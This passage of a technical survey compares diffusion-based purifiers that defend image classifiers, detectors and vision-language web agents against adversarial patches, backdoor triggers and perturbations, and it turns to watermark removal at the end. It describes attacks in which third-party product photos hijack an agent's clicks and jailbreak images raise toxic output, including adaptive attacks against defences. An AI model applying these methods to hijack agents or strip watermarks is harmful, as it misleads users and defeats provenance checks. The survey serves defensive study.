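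With DiffPAD, the classifier from the JPEG comparison had 82.3% accuracy on both clean images and images attacked with AdvP. DiffPAD took 2.45 seconds per image, compared with 8.59 for DiffPure. SAC and Jedi, two older patch defences that do not use diffusion, took about 0.3 seconds per image and reached about 80% accuracy under the same attack.

The table shows results for an Inception-v3 classifier against attackers who used BPDA. The test images were again ones that the unprotected classifier had labelled correctly.

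| Defence | Accuracy under AdvP | Accuracy under LaVAN | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 8.2% | 100.0% |
| DiffPure | 10.5% | 15.2% | 65.2% |
| DIFFender | 88.3% | 71.9% | 91.4% |
| DiffPAD | 90.0% | 88.3% | 94.1% |

These attacks are probably far from the strongest possible. Fu and colleagues approximated DiffPAD's gradient by treating its output as equal to its input. But DiffPAD discards the patch's pixels once it has found them, so the approximation is wrong for the pixels the attacker controls. The attack therefore strengthens the patch against the bare classifier rather than optimizing it to escape detection by DiffPAD. Wei and colleagues' attack on DIFFender also passed gradients through the thresholding step, which gives the attacker some information about the mask. Fu and colleagues copied the DIFFender results from that earlier work, so the 16-point gap under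 LaVAN may partly reflect a difference between the attacks.

Both groups also tested what inpainting adds once the patch has been found. When Wei and colleagues blacked out the region instead of inpainting it, accuracy under AdvP fell from 88.3% to 84.0%. The same change to DiffPAD lowered accuracy by about two points in a test without BPDA. For these classifiers, finding the patch provides most of the protection, and inpainting matters mainly when the patch hid something important.

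DIFFender also worked on printed stickers attached to real objects, raising accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% when the camera faced the object directly. It needed changes for infrared cameras, because the original version made a detector miss 42.2% of the pedestrians it had previously found in infrared images without a patch. After Wei and colleagues adapted the prompts to infrared, that figure fell to 7.0%. The new version also cut the success rate of one infrared patch attack from 84.4% without a defence to 14.8%. An inpainting model therefore has to suit the type of image it repairs, or it can harm detection even when there is no patch.

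### Looking for a region that does not belong

A patch usually comes from a different source than the photograph around it. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two signs of this, neither of which requires examples of attacks. The first is that a patch and its surroundings should have low mutual information, meaning that the pixel values of one reveal little about those of the other. The second is that areas with different compression histories respond differently to JPEG compression, so PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings and records how much each area changes.

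PAD adds the two maps with equal weight and keeps roughly the highest-scoring fifth of the image. This gives a blurry outline, which PAD sharpens with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose model that divides an image into objects and parts. The mask includes every SAM segment with more than half its area in the high-scoring part. PAD then fills the mask with black pixels instead of regenerating the content, though its search could be combined with an inpainting model.

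Jing and colleagues tested PAD with object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. In a set of photographs of people, one digitally inserted patch reduced a detector's mAP from 96.1% to 50.4%, and PAD raised it to 84.6%. On clean photographs, PAD changed the score by only 0.02 points.

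PAD did worse with patches that looked natural. It found every patch of random-looking noise but only 31% of the patches in one natural-looking design. For that design, mAP rose only from 60.7% to 68.4%. An attacker who knew about PAD could try to exploit this by choosing a pattern that blends in. Printing the patch also helps the attacker, because a camera captures it together with the rest of the scene and both then have the same compression history. Jing and colleagues report that the compression sign is then weaker and mutual information more useful. Their main experiments do not include patches designed to evade PAD.

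### Redrawing everything, then keeping only part of it

Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, reverse the order of searching and inpainting. Their method, DisPatch, first redraws the whole image, then uses the result both to find the patch and to replace it. It works as follows:

1. Resize the image to 512 × 512 pixels and divide it into a 32 × 32 grid, so that each cell is 16 pixels wide.
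2. Inpaint the cells that would be white on a checkerboard, with the black cells as context.
3. Inpaint the black cells of the original image, this time with the white cells as context.
4. Combine the newly drawn cells into a complete second version of the image.
5. Measure the colour difference between the two versions at every pixel and smooth the result.
6. Sort the pixels into two groups, large and small differences, with a standard clustering algorithm (k-means).
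7. Replace the pixels in the large-difference group with their redrawn versions and keep the original pixels everywhere else.

The two masks together cover the image, so DisPatch needs only two inpainting passes. With five denoising steps per pass, it took 0.32 seconds per image on an A100, while PAD took more than a minute in the same comparison.

The clustering step splits the pixels into two groups even when there is no patch, so DisPatch replaces part of almost every image. This did little harm in Ma and colleagues' tests. On clean photographs, the average mAP of three detectors rose from 93.9% to 95.1%, while average recall, a measure of how many objects the detectors find, fell from 71.8% to 70.5%. Ma and colleagues trained the inpainting model on the same photographs as the detectors, and they suggest that mAP rose because redrawing may make images look more like the detectors' training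 data. A defender without similar data might not see this benefit.

Under attacks that hide people from the detector, average mAP was 68.6% without a defence, 87.2% with PAD and 89.3% with DisPatch, though PAD had slightly better recall. In videos of a person wearing a printed patch indoors, DisPatch reduced the attack's success rate against one detector from 99% to 20%.

Other patches make a detector report an object that isn't there. The APRICOT collection contains photographs of such patches in real scenes, each designed to produce a particular false object. When Jing and colleagues counted only that object, attacks against PAD succeeded just 2.27% of the time. Ma and colleagues counted false objects of any kind, and found that attacks succeeded on 42.4% of photographs without a defence, 33.8% with PAD and 24.8% with DisPatch. In some of the failures, the detector mistook PAD's black shapes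 for objects. Inpainting therefore helps detectors more than the small gains for classifiers suggest, although many attacks still succeed.

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, optimizing the patch both to hide a person from the detector and to change as little as possible when DisPatch redrew it. The goals conflicted. Without the second goal, the patch lowered the undefended detector's mAP to 49.8%. Adding it with a weight of 0.5 raised mAP to 76.1%, so the patch was much less effective even without DisPatch. With DisPatch, mAP stayed above 90% at every weight they tried.

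This is better evidence than a BPDA test, but a stronger attack should be possible. Ma and colleagues did not try a weight below 0.5, which might produce a patch that is both harmful and hard to find. Their attack also optimises the patch against the unprotected detector, not against the detector's output after the repair. A direct attack would compute gradients through both inpainting passes and average them over many runs. Current hardware should be able to run this attack, because DisPatch uses only ten denoising steps in total, far fewer than DiffPure.

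### Testing each region on the classifier

A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary-looking object, such as a sticky note, that no image statistic would mark as strange. To work, though, it must change the classifier's prediction. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) use this property in TRIM, a defence that needs only the classifier's predictions. The defender doesn't need to know the classifier's weights or what the trigger looks like.

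TRIM first divides the image into segments with SAM. It discards tiny segments, merges those that overlap heavily, and skips any that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background. It then inpaints each remaining segment separately, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and runs the classifier on each result. If the label changes, TRIM marks the segment as a suspected trigger. After testing all the segments, it combines the suspected triggers into a single mask and inpaints the masked area of the original image once. The classifier then labels the result.

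Take an invented example, a photograph of a stop sign with a yellow sticky note beside the lettering. The classifier has a backdoor and labels the image "speed limit". SAM finds three segments:

| Segment (invented) | Share of the image | TRIM's test | Label after inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face of the sign | 40% | skipped as too large | none |
| Sticky note | 2% | inpainted | stop |
| Pole | 5% | inpainted | speed limit |

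Only inpainting the note changes the label, so the mask covers just the note. TRIM fills that area of the original photograph with plain red sign, and the classifier's final label is "stop".

Testing every segment would be slow, so TRIM remembers earlier results. A separate network turns each segment into a list of numbers, z, and TRIM compares it with the lists z′ from earlier segments:

similarity = exp(−γ · ‖z − z′‖²)

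The constant γ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the distance between the two lists grows. If the similarity to an earlier segment exceeds 0.9, TRIM reuses that segment's label, "harmless" or "trigger". After 1,000 images, TRIM inpainted 28% of new segments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10.

The average attack success rate fell from 97.9% to 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.5% to 5.1% on the ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy fell by about six points on CIFAR-10 and about five on the ImageNet subset. It can fall much further in individual cases, as it did from 89.5% to 76.2% with one CIFAR-10 backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer. The next table gives results for different kinds of trigger, on CIFAR-10 except in the last row.

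| Trigger | Attack success without TRIM | With TRIM | Clean accuracy without TRIM | With TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small fixed patch | 97.2% | 3.3% | 91.3% | 87.2% |
| Two separate patches | 91.6% | 3.5% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| One trigger split into scattered pieces | 88.2% | 2.0% | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| A different pattern for each image | 98.1% | 16.3% | 90.6% | 86.0% |
| Natural-looking and varied (ImageNet subset) | 91.6% | 5.1% | 84.2% | 78.7% |

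The last row supports the idea behind TRIM, because a trigger that looks natural still has to change the label. Patterns that vary between images are harder for TRIM because past verdicts are less useful and the pattern may not form a neat segment. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also report good results for "blended" triggers, which mix a faint pattern into the image. But the triggers in their main comparison measured only 3 × 3 pixels, so those results do not show that TRIM can handle a pattern blended over the whole image.

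TRIM's running time depends mostly on how it fills the segments. Stable Diffusion takes 5.87 seconds per fill, while a simple algorithm that spreads colour inwards from the surrounding pixels takes 0.02 seconds. An ImageNet photograph has about 50 segments, so testing them all with Stable Diffusion would take about five minutes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an average of about seven seconds per photograph, which suggests that most of the tests used the simple algorithm or a stored verdict.

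Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test an attacker who knows about TRIM. Such an attacker would choose the backdoor trigger before training the classifier and could pick, for example, one that covers more than a quarter of the image or one that SAM would merge with the main object.

### The same test for perturbations without a location

*MSID* (Popovici, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies partial regeneration to norm-bounded perturbations, which change every pixel and so leave no separate altered region to find. The idea is that the classifier's wrong answer may depend mainly on a few regions, so redrawing only those could correct it.

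MSID divides the image into superpixels, small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It blurs one superpixel at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. It does this at three scales, because a perturbation may act through fine details or larger shapes. For an ImageNet photograph, the scales have 100, 200 and 300 superpixels, so the classifier runs about 600 times before inpainting begins. MSID averages the three sensitivity maps, weighting the finest scale most, and groups the pixels into a mask of sensitive regions.

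These regions often contain the object itself, and an inpainting model might draw something else if the whole object were masked. MSID therefore leaves a scattered grid of original pixels visible inside the mask to guide the model, then removes the visible traces of the grid in a final step. However, the pixels in the grid still carry the perturbation, as does everything outside the mask.

MSID still did well against grey-box attackers. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.2% on clean images and 87.9% under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 76.4% and 74.8%, compared with 67.8% and 66.2% for DiffPure. MSID also kept 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that recolours parts of the image, a type of change that DiffPure handles badly.

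MSID's advantage over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is doubtful. Popovici lists DiffPure at 78.2% under AutoAttack, but Nie and colleagues measured 89.6% against an attacker who didn't know about the purifier, slightly above MSID's result. The thesis's adaptive attack is BPDA, which here treats the purifier's output as equal to its input when computing gradients. This attack is too weak to show whether MSID would withstand an attacker who moved the perturbation's effect into regions that MSID leaves unchanged.

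### How the search and the repair fail

These defences fail most obviously when they do not find the patch. DIFFender, DiffPAD and DisPatch all look for areas that a diffusion model redraws differently, and PAD looks for areas with unusual statistics. A patch that looks like normal image content can weaken all of these signs. DIFFender's lowest scores on ImageNet were against realistic stickers, such as cartoon characters, placed where they confuse the classifier most. With Inception-v3, it raised accuracy from 39.8% to only 53.5%, even though the stickers were not designed to evade it. DiffPAD looks for a single square, so it may also miss patches with other shapes, such as a pair of adversarial glasses, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

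TRIM does not depend on how the patch looks, but it can fail when an image has several triggers. Suppose the invented stop sign has two sticky notes, each of which is enough to activate the backdoor. Inpainting either note leaves the other in place, so the label stays "speed limit" and TRIM marks neither. Testing pairs of segments would solve this, but 50 segments form 1,225 pairs, which would take about two hours per image at 5.87 seconds per fill.

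Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this weakness, although TRIM did well in their test with two patches. They point out that once TRIM has identified the dominant trigger in one image, it can recognise that trigger in later images and look for the weaker one. They describe the final step inconsistently. In the main text, TRIM inpaints all the suspicious segments together, but according to the appendix, in realistic use it removes only the first trigger it finds. A trigger split into scattered pieces is easier to handle if the backdoor needs most of the pieces, because removing one or two may be enough to change the label.

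TRIM can also make the opposite error and erase the object itself. If the invented sign were farther from the camera, its face might cover only 10% of the image, and TRIM would no longer skip it. Inpainting the face would remove the sign and probably change the label, so TRIM would mark the face as a trigger. The test shows only that a segment affects the label, and the object the classifier is supposed to recognise does too.

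The size limit is TRIM's main protection against this error, and the results are very sensitive to it. In one test on the ImageNet subset, clean accuracy was 78.5% with what appears to be the same limit set to 15% of the image, 62.0% at 35% and 38.2% at 50%. Similar damage can occur when TRIM wrongly matches a harmless segment to an earlier trigger in its memory. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy lowered the similarity required for a match from 0.95 to 0.80, clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 24.9%.

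DisPatch can also erase objects that fit inside one cell of its grid. With cells twice as wide, it visibly damaged a snowboarder's head and feet in one photograph. Halving the cell width instead left the inpainting model too little context, produced a visible checkerboard pattern, and lowered one detector's mAP under attack from 90.3% to 74.7%.

Inpainting cannot recover what a patch has covered, even with a perfect mask. It fills the gap with something plausible, which works if the hidden part was sky or fur but may not if it was the only feature that identified the object. DIFFender's accuracy fell from 88.3% with patches covering 5% of the image to 56.6% with patches covering 15%. Some of that drop may come from poorer masks, since Wei and colleagues tuned the method only on 5% patches.

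Finally, the inpainting model can recreate the patch. It fills the masked area based on the surrounding pixels, so if the mask leaves a rim of the yellow note uncovered, the model may continue the yellow into that area. The simple algorithm in TRIM is especially prone to this because it fills each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. DIFFender reduces the risk by widening its masks slightly beyond the patch.

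DisPatch cannot avoid the problem this way. A patch usually spans many cells of the checkerboard, so about half of it remains visible as context in each pass. This probably explains why Ma and colleagues still saw patch-like patterns in some repaired images. In their tests the patterns no longer affected the detector, but an adaptive attacker could try to design a patch that still works after the model has redrawn it from the visible parts.

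## Purifying what a vision-language agent sees

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. In an agent, software gives the model a screenshot and carries out the action the model chooses, such as clicking on a product. A purifier can clean the screenshot before it reaches the model, but most diffusion purifiers come from work on classifiers, whose test images contain little small text. Purifying text-heavy images does much less harm at full resolution than after shrinking them. One four-step purifier resists attacks far better than JPEG compression, but an attacker who knows about it can still make the agent fail on about 40% of pages.

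### One image on someone else's page

A typical web agent takes a screenshot and makes a numbered list of the buttons, links and products on the page. The model reads both, along with the user's request, and replies with the number of an item to click. The agent clicks it and repeats the process with a new screenshot.

Third parties supply much of a vision-language agent's input. A seller on a trusted shopping site, for example, can add an adversarial perturbation to a product photo before uploading it. The seller can't change the site's code or the user's request, and doesn't know where on the page the photo will appear. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) built perturbations for this situation in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, using full access to the agent's code and its open model. Over 2,250 tasks, the agents carried out the attacker's chosen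 action 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack. Defences adapted to the new attack reduced its success only when they also made the agents much worse at ordinary tasks.

*Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) studies an agent choosing among five products in a web shop. The attacker alters one product's photo but can't aim for a particular click because the photo's position varies. The perturbation therefore draws the model's attention to the photo, wherever it is. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, the agent chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% when the photo was unaltered. The attack also worked on fine-tuned versions of the open models used to build it, so an attacker doesn't need the exact model a company has deployed.

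Other attack images are jailbreaks, which make a model produce toxic text or help with requests it would normally refuse.

### The noise that purification leaves behind

Even random noise can impair a vision-language model. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to the images in MM-Vet, a general test of visual skills, and InternVL2-8B's score fell from 59.9% to 54.4%. Noise also weakened safety training. The researchers gave another model, MiniGPT-4, an image with each of 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. An automatic classifier rated 34.8% of the model's responses as toxic when the image was clean and 44.1% when it was noisy.

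This matters because the difference between DiffPure's output and the original image resembles random noise. Wang and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the purified one and found that, for t* between 0.05 and 0.15, the differences roughly followed a bell curve. But their statistics don't account for where each value is in the image, so they cannot show that the adversarial pattern is gone.

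The toxicity test gives better evidence. Jailbreak images with perturbations of up to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 raised MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic responses to 53.6%, 59.4% and 67.2%. After DiffPure at t* = 0.05, all three rates were between 44.5% and 45.5%, about the same as with plain noise. Purification removed the attack's effect beyond that of noise, but the rate was still about ten points higher than with a clean image.

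Wang and colleagues' defence, DiffPure-VLM, therefore combines DiffPure with a model that tolerates noise. They fine-tuned each model's vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the language model, on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 general ones, and added random noise to 70% of the training images. This took about three hours on one A100 processor. The table shows the share of the fine-tuned models' responses that were toxic, with perturbations of up to 32/255 and purification at t* = 0.05.

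| Fine-tuned model | Clean image | Attacked image | Attacked and purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Fine-tuning alone left all three models vulnerable, but adding the purifier brought them close to their clean rates. On MM-Vet, fine-tuning lowered InternVL2's score by 3.7 points and LLaVA's by 2.7, while MiniGPT-4's rose slightly. The attacks tested were all grey-box.

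### How much noise to add, and where

DiffPure uses the same noise level for every image and every pixel. Three later purifiers adjust the level to the input, which is meant to remove more of the attack while damaging the image less.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image until its embedding changes little from one step to the next. The embedding is a list of numbers, computed by an encoder, that represents the image's content. DiffCAP raises t in steps of 0.01 and compares each new embedding with the previous one. When their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and starts denoising.

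To choose this threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. They then took the average score of the clean images.

They support the rule with a version of the certified smoothing theorem. Beyond some noise level, a noisy attacked image gets the same most likely label as a noisy clean one. But the theorem requires far more noise than DiffCAP normally adds. For example, if an attacker has changed every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by 2/255, and noisy copies of the clean photograph get the right label 84% of the time and one wrong label 16%, the guarantee begins at t ≈ 0.6. DiffCAP usually stops well below 0.075. A settled embedding doesn't prove that the perturbation is harmless either, because every image eventually changes less with each further step.

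The rule preserved more detail than DiffPure. The next table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B against a grey-box attacker using perturbations of up to 4/255. CIDEr measures how well captions match ones written by people, and TextVQA is a set of questions about text in photographs. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression.

| Defence | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
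|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffPure did little harm to the captions but lowered scores on clean TextVQA images by 16 points, and even DiffCAP lowered them by almost nine. This is because a caption can still be right after the purifier redraws some details, but an answer about a sign depends on the exact letters. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

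Fu and colleagues also tried a jailbreak image with 40 harmful prompts. MiniGPT-4 broke its rules on 16 of the prompts with a clean image, 24 with the jailbreak image, and 14 after DiffCAP purified the jailbreak image. An adaptive attack on LLaVA lowered the caption score only from 122.2 to 114.9, but the attack used BPDA, which is weak against diffusion purifiers.

SSNI, the method in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, estimates how unusual each image is before adding noise. It averages the diffusion model's score over several low noise levels and takes the length s of the result. Attacked images tend to have a larger s. SSNI's main version then sets the noise level to

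t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ))

Here μ is the average s of clean images, τ controls how sharply the noise level rises, and b allows it to exceed the usual t*. An image with s = μ gets half the maximum noise. On CIFAR-10, SSNI mainly reduced the damage to clean images, raising DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.71% to 93.29% but its robust accuracy only from 47.98% to 48.63%. On ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 30.34% to 33.66%.

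*Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DC, which adds different amounts of noise to different parts of an image. The method is based on the assumption that a perturbation does most of its harm where the classifier responds most strongly. DC measures how strongly the classifier responds at each position in several of its layers, and positions above a threshold in any layer form a mask. On ImageNet, DC noises the masked region to t = 0.4 and the rest to t = 0.2.

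The denoiser is designed for images with the same noise level everywhere, so DC first inpaints the masked region from 0.4 down to 0.2, then denoises the whole image normally below 0.2.

On ImageNet, DC had 74.51% clean accuracy, and 60.06% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT. DiffPure's best robust accuracy in the same comparison was 48.24%, at t* = 0.3, with 72.85% clean accuracy. Pei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the uneven noise. However, DC also adds a round of noising and denoising at each step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect.

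Attention can also guide a purifier that doesn't use a diffusion model. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) uses the vision-language model's attention to choose noise that counteracts the attack.

### Why resolution matters for text

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested DC, SSNI and DiffCAP on the images given to an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B. Earlier evaluations of defences for such agents had covered JPEG, blur and noise but no diffusion purifier. The paper's test procedure, AgenticPure, consists of TextVQA and a product search in a web shop. In the search, the agent sees a page of 960 × 540 pixels with five product cards and answers with a number. Each card has a photo above a product number, a price and a rating.

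The diffusion model in these purifiers works on 256 × 256-pixel images. DC's original software shrinks every input to that size, so a 176-pixel-wide product photo ends up about 47 pixels wide. Lin and colleagues instead cut the image into overlapping 256 × 256 tiles, purified each tile and blended the overlaps. They also made a version of DC with four denoising steps instead of 200. Performance losses on clean inputs are in percentage points, and times are for purifying one web-shop page once.

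| Purifier | Clean cost, TextVQA | Clean cost, web shop | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step DC, image resized | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| Four-step DC, tiles | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| 200-step DC, tiles | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 | 2.5 | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

On a separate set of 1,000 TextVQA questions, four-step DC cost 41.5 points with resizing and 5.9 with tiles.

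Resolution explains most of this gap, but the number of purifications also matters. The 4.0-point loss was measured with a majority vote over 20 purifications, while the resized version used eight. With a single purification, four-step DC on tiles lost 10.8 points on average, about as many as 200-step DC did. Each purification can garble different letters, and the vote corrects many of these errors. But purifying a TextVQA image 20 times takes 28 seconds if the purifications run one after another, at 1.41 seconds each.

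Even at full resolution, purification can substantially lower some models' scores. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resizing lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points, and four-step DC on tiles still lowered it by about 26. SSNI lowered it by 2.1 points and DiffCAP by 0.1, probably because they add less noise.

### Compared with JPEG and other simple transformations

JPEG compression can also remove a perturbation, and it takes very little time. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. For example, if the step is 16, a strength of 35 becomes 32. A perturbation that changes this strength by less than 5 disappears, because the result still rounds to 32.

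An attacker can optimise the perturbation to survive compression. Lin and colleagues cite a result from Seip and Hein, in which JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate of Seip and Hein's attack from 93.3% to 21.6%, but including JPEG in the optimisation raised it to 53.3%.

Lin and colleagues found that protection also depends on which settings the attacker prepares for. They attacked 126 TextVQA images with perturbations of up to 8/255. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against a set of attacks hardened on qualities of 60 and above, but only 57.1% when the set also included an attack hardened on qualities down to 10. Four-step DC kept 87.6% against the expanded set.

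In the main web shop tests, a grey-box attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255. Such changes are visible, but two people could still identify the products as accurately as in clean photos. Some perturbations were smooth and low-frequency, and others were made to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur of the kind a website might apply.

A defence can always gain robustness by damaging the image more, so Lin and colleagues compared settings with similar clean costs. Four-step DC cost 3.0 points in the web shop. For each simple transformation, they chose the setting with the largest clean cost that was no higher than this:

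- JPEG at quality 60.
- Three bits per colour value, which leaves only eight levels.
- Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255.

Against the hardened perturbations, DC kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 pages, while the best of these transformations kept 40.0%. DC also did better on 273 other pages, where accuracy under the worst attack from the full set was 83.2% with DC and at most 44.0% with the simple transformations. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy under the hardened attacks was 78.3% with DC and at most 28.3% with the transformations matched to it. Stronger compression helped but still did worse than DC. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points.

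Testing only a weaker attack would have made JPEG and blur look effective. They kept 95.0% to 96.7% accuracy on these pages against Seip and Hein's original method at 8/255, but 28.3% to 31.7% against the larger, hardened perturbations.

### Why choosing where to purify did not help

DC's attention mask contributed little. Against the full set of web-shop attacks, four-step DC had 87.5% accuracy with the mask and 84.2% without it. On the 273 other pages, the difference was 1.6 points. Both differences were within the margin of error. Extending the mask to the whole page reduced accuracy to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on clean pages by 8.5 points.

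DC adds noise at t = 0.2 even outside the mask, and a fixed level of 0.2 over the whole page was enough to keep accuracy under attack at 85.0%. A fixed level of 0.1 kept it at 51.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 point, 0.3 kept it at 88.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points, and 0.4 kept it at 81.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 15.5 points. As with DiffPure on classifiers, an intermediate level, here 0.3, was best for robustness.

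Estimating the noise level from the image did worse than fixing it. SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed level of 0.175, with the same accuracy on clean pages, kept 75.0%. SSNI did beat a fixed level equal to its own average of 0.048, which kept only 33.3%, so varying the noise helped somewhat. But SSNI barely raised the level where the attack was. On tiles containing the attacked photo, the estimate was about 0.078 before a low-frequency attack and rose by only 0.001 afterwards. Lin and colleagues conclude that the estimator does not distinguish such a perturbation from ordinary content. DiffCAP's stopping rule also did worse than the fixed level of 0.175, with 28.3% to 35.0% accuracy in five variants.

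There is also a more basic limit to selective purification here, because the agent's decision, the attack and the clean cost all depend on the same small part of the image. Lin and colleagues tested each separately:

- **The decision.** With the correct product's photo blanked out, the undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about what guessing would give. Blanking another product's photo left it at 93.5%.
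- **The attack.** Perturbing only the letters in TextVQA images succeeded on 64% of 50 images. Perturbing an equal area without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images, though with a shorter attack. At equal length, the attack on the letters succeeded on 50%.
- **The clean cost.** Purifying only the product photos did about as much harm to accuracy as purifying the whole page. Purifying everything except the photos cost 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

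Purifying only the product photo barely helps, because the purifier still has to add enough noise to the photo to disrupt the attack, and that noise can make the product harder to recognise.

These results do not rule out every kind of mask. DC's mask covered 15% of the page, too little to include all five photos, which covered about 30%. A mask fitted exactly to the photos might behave differently, but the test on clean inputs suggests it would do no less harm. Lin and colleagues propose that any method that adjusts to the input should have to beat a fixed noise level that does the same harm on clean inputs.

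### When the attacker knows the purifier

Lin and colleagues also optimised perturbations through each defence, using the same page they then tested the agent on. For the diffusion purifiers, they used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through every denoising step. The table gives accuracy on 60 web-shop pages, or 20 for SSNI and DiffCAP.

| Defence | Clean cost, points | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
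|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Four-step DC, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

DC lost 30 points but stayed well ahead of JPEG. The version with more noise outside the mask (t = 0.3 instead of 0.2) lost only about eight points, but it reduced performance on clean images slightly more.

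The diffusion purifiers' results are only upper bounds on their robustness, because the attack ran for just 60 steps and averaged over only two random purifications at each step. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps and added a restart, in a check on 20 pages, accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC and 15 points for the fixed level. DC started that check at 97.5% accuracy, far above its 57.5% in the main test, so the check is weak evidence of how much further the main figure could fall.

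In a more worrying check on ten pages, Lin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 128/255, half the brightness range, and DC still had 30% accuracy. An attacker with that much freedom should be able to change the photo almost beyond recognition, so the search probably missed perturbations that would have worked. Increasing the limit from 8/255 to 24/255 also did not lower DC's accuracy.

The adaptive comparison may exaggerate DC's advantage over JPEG. The attack on JPEG used BPDA, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found works relatively well on compression, so JPEG's 8.3% is probably closer to its true robustness than DC's score is to DC's.

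The attacker in the test knew which competing products would appear on the page, which a real seller would not. The test also used only 60 pages, so the 95% interval for DC's 57.5% is wide, from 45.0% to 70.0%.

Finally, each test covers a single decision, while an agent may make many in one task. Without an attack, the undefended agent chose correctly on 93% of web-shop pages and the agent with DC on 90%. If a task needed ten such choices, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, DC would lower the success rate from 48% to 35%. An attacker could also place altered images on several pages, which Lin and colleagues did not test.

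## Invisible watermarks: full regeneration and SemanticRegen

People who purify a watermarked image may want to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph, or to reuse someone else's work without being detected. Adding a little noise to the image and then denoising it removes most watermarks that change the image only slightly. Watermarks that affect its coarse structure survive this, and removing them usually changes the picture much more. SemanticRegen, a method from 2025, tries to avoid these larger changes by redrawing only the background. It weakens the watermark that was hardest to remove in its tests, but its published scores overstate both how well it removes watermarks and how well it preserves the image.

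### Where the signal sits and what a detector tests

Some methods add a watermark to a finished image. DwtDctSvd, an older method, slightly changes the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the image. HiDDeN, RivaGAN and StegaStamp instead use a pair of trained networks, one to add a residual to the pixels and the other to read the bits back. StegaStamp's residual is stronger because it has to survive the image being displayed on a screen and photographed.

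Other methods add the watermark while a model is generating the picture. Stable Signature fine-tunes the decoder of a latent diffusion model so that every picture it produces carries the same bits. Tree-Ring starts earlier, by placing a ring-shaped pattern among the frequencies of the initial noise (Aistov, Abud and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*). The model turns that noise into a picture, so the pattern influences the composition.

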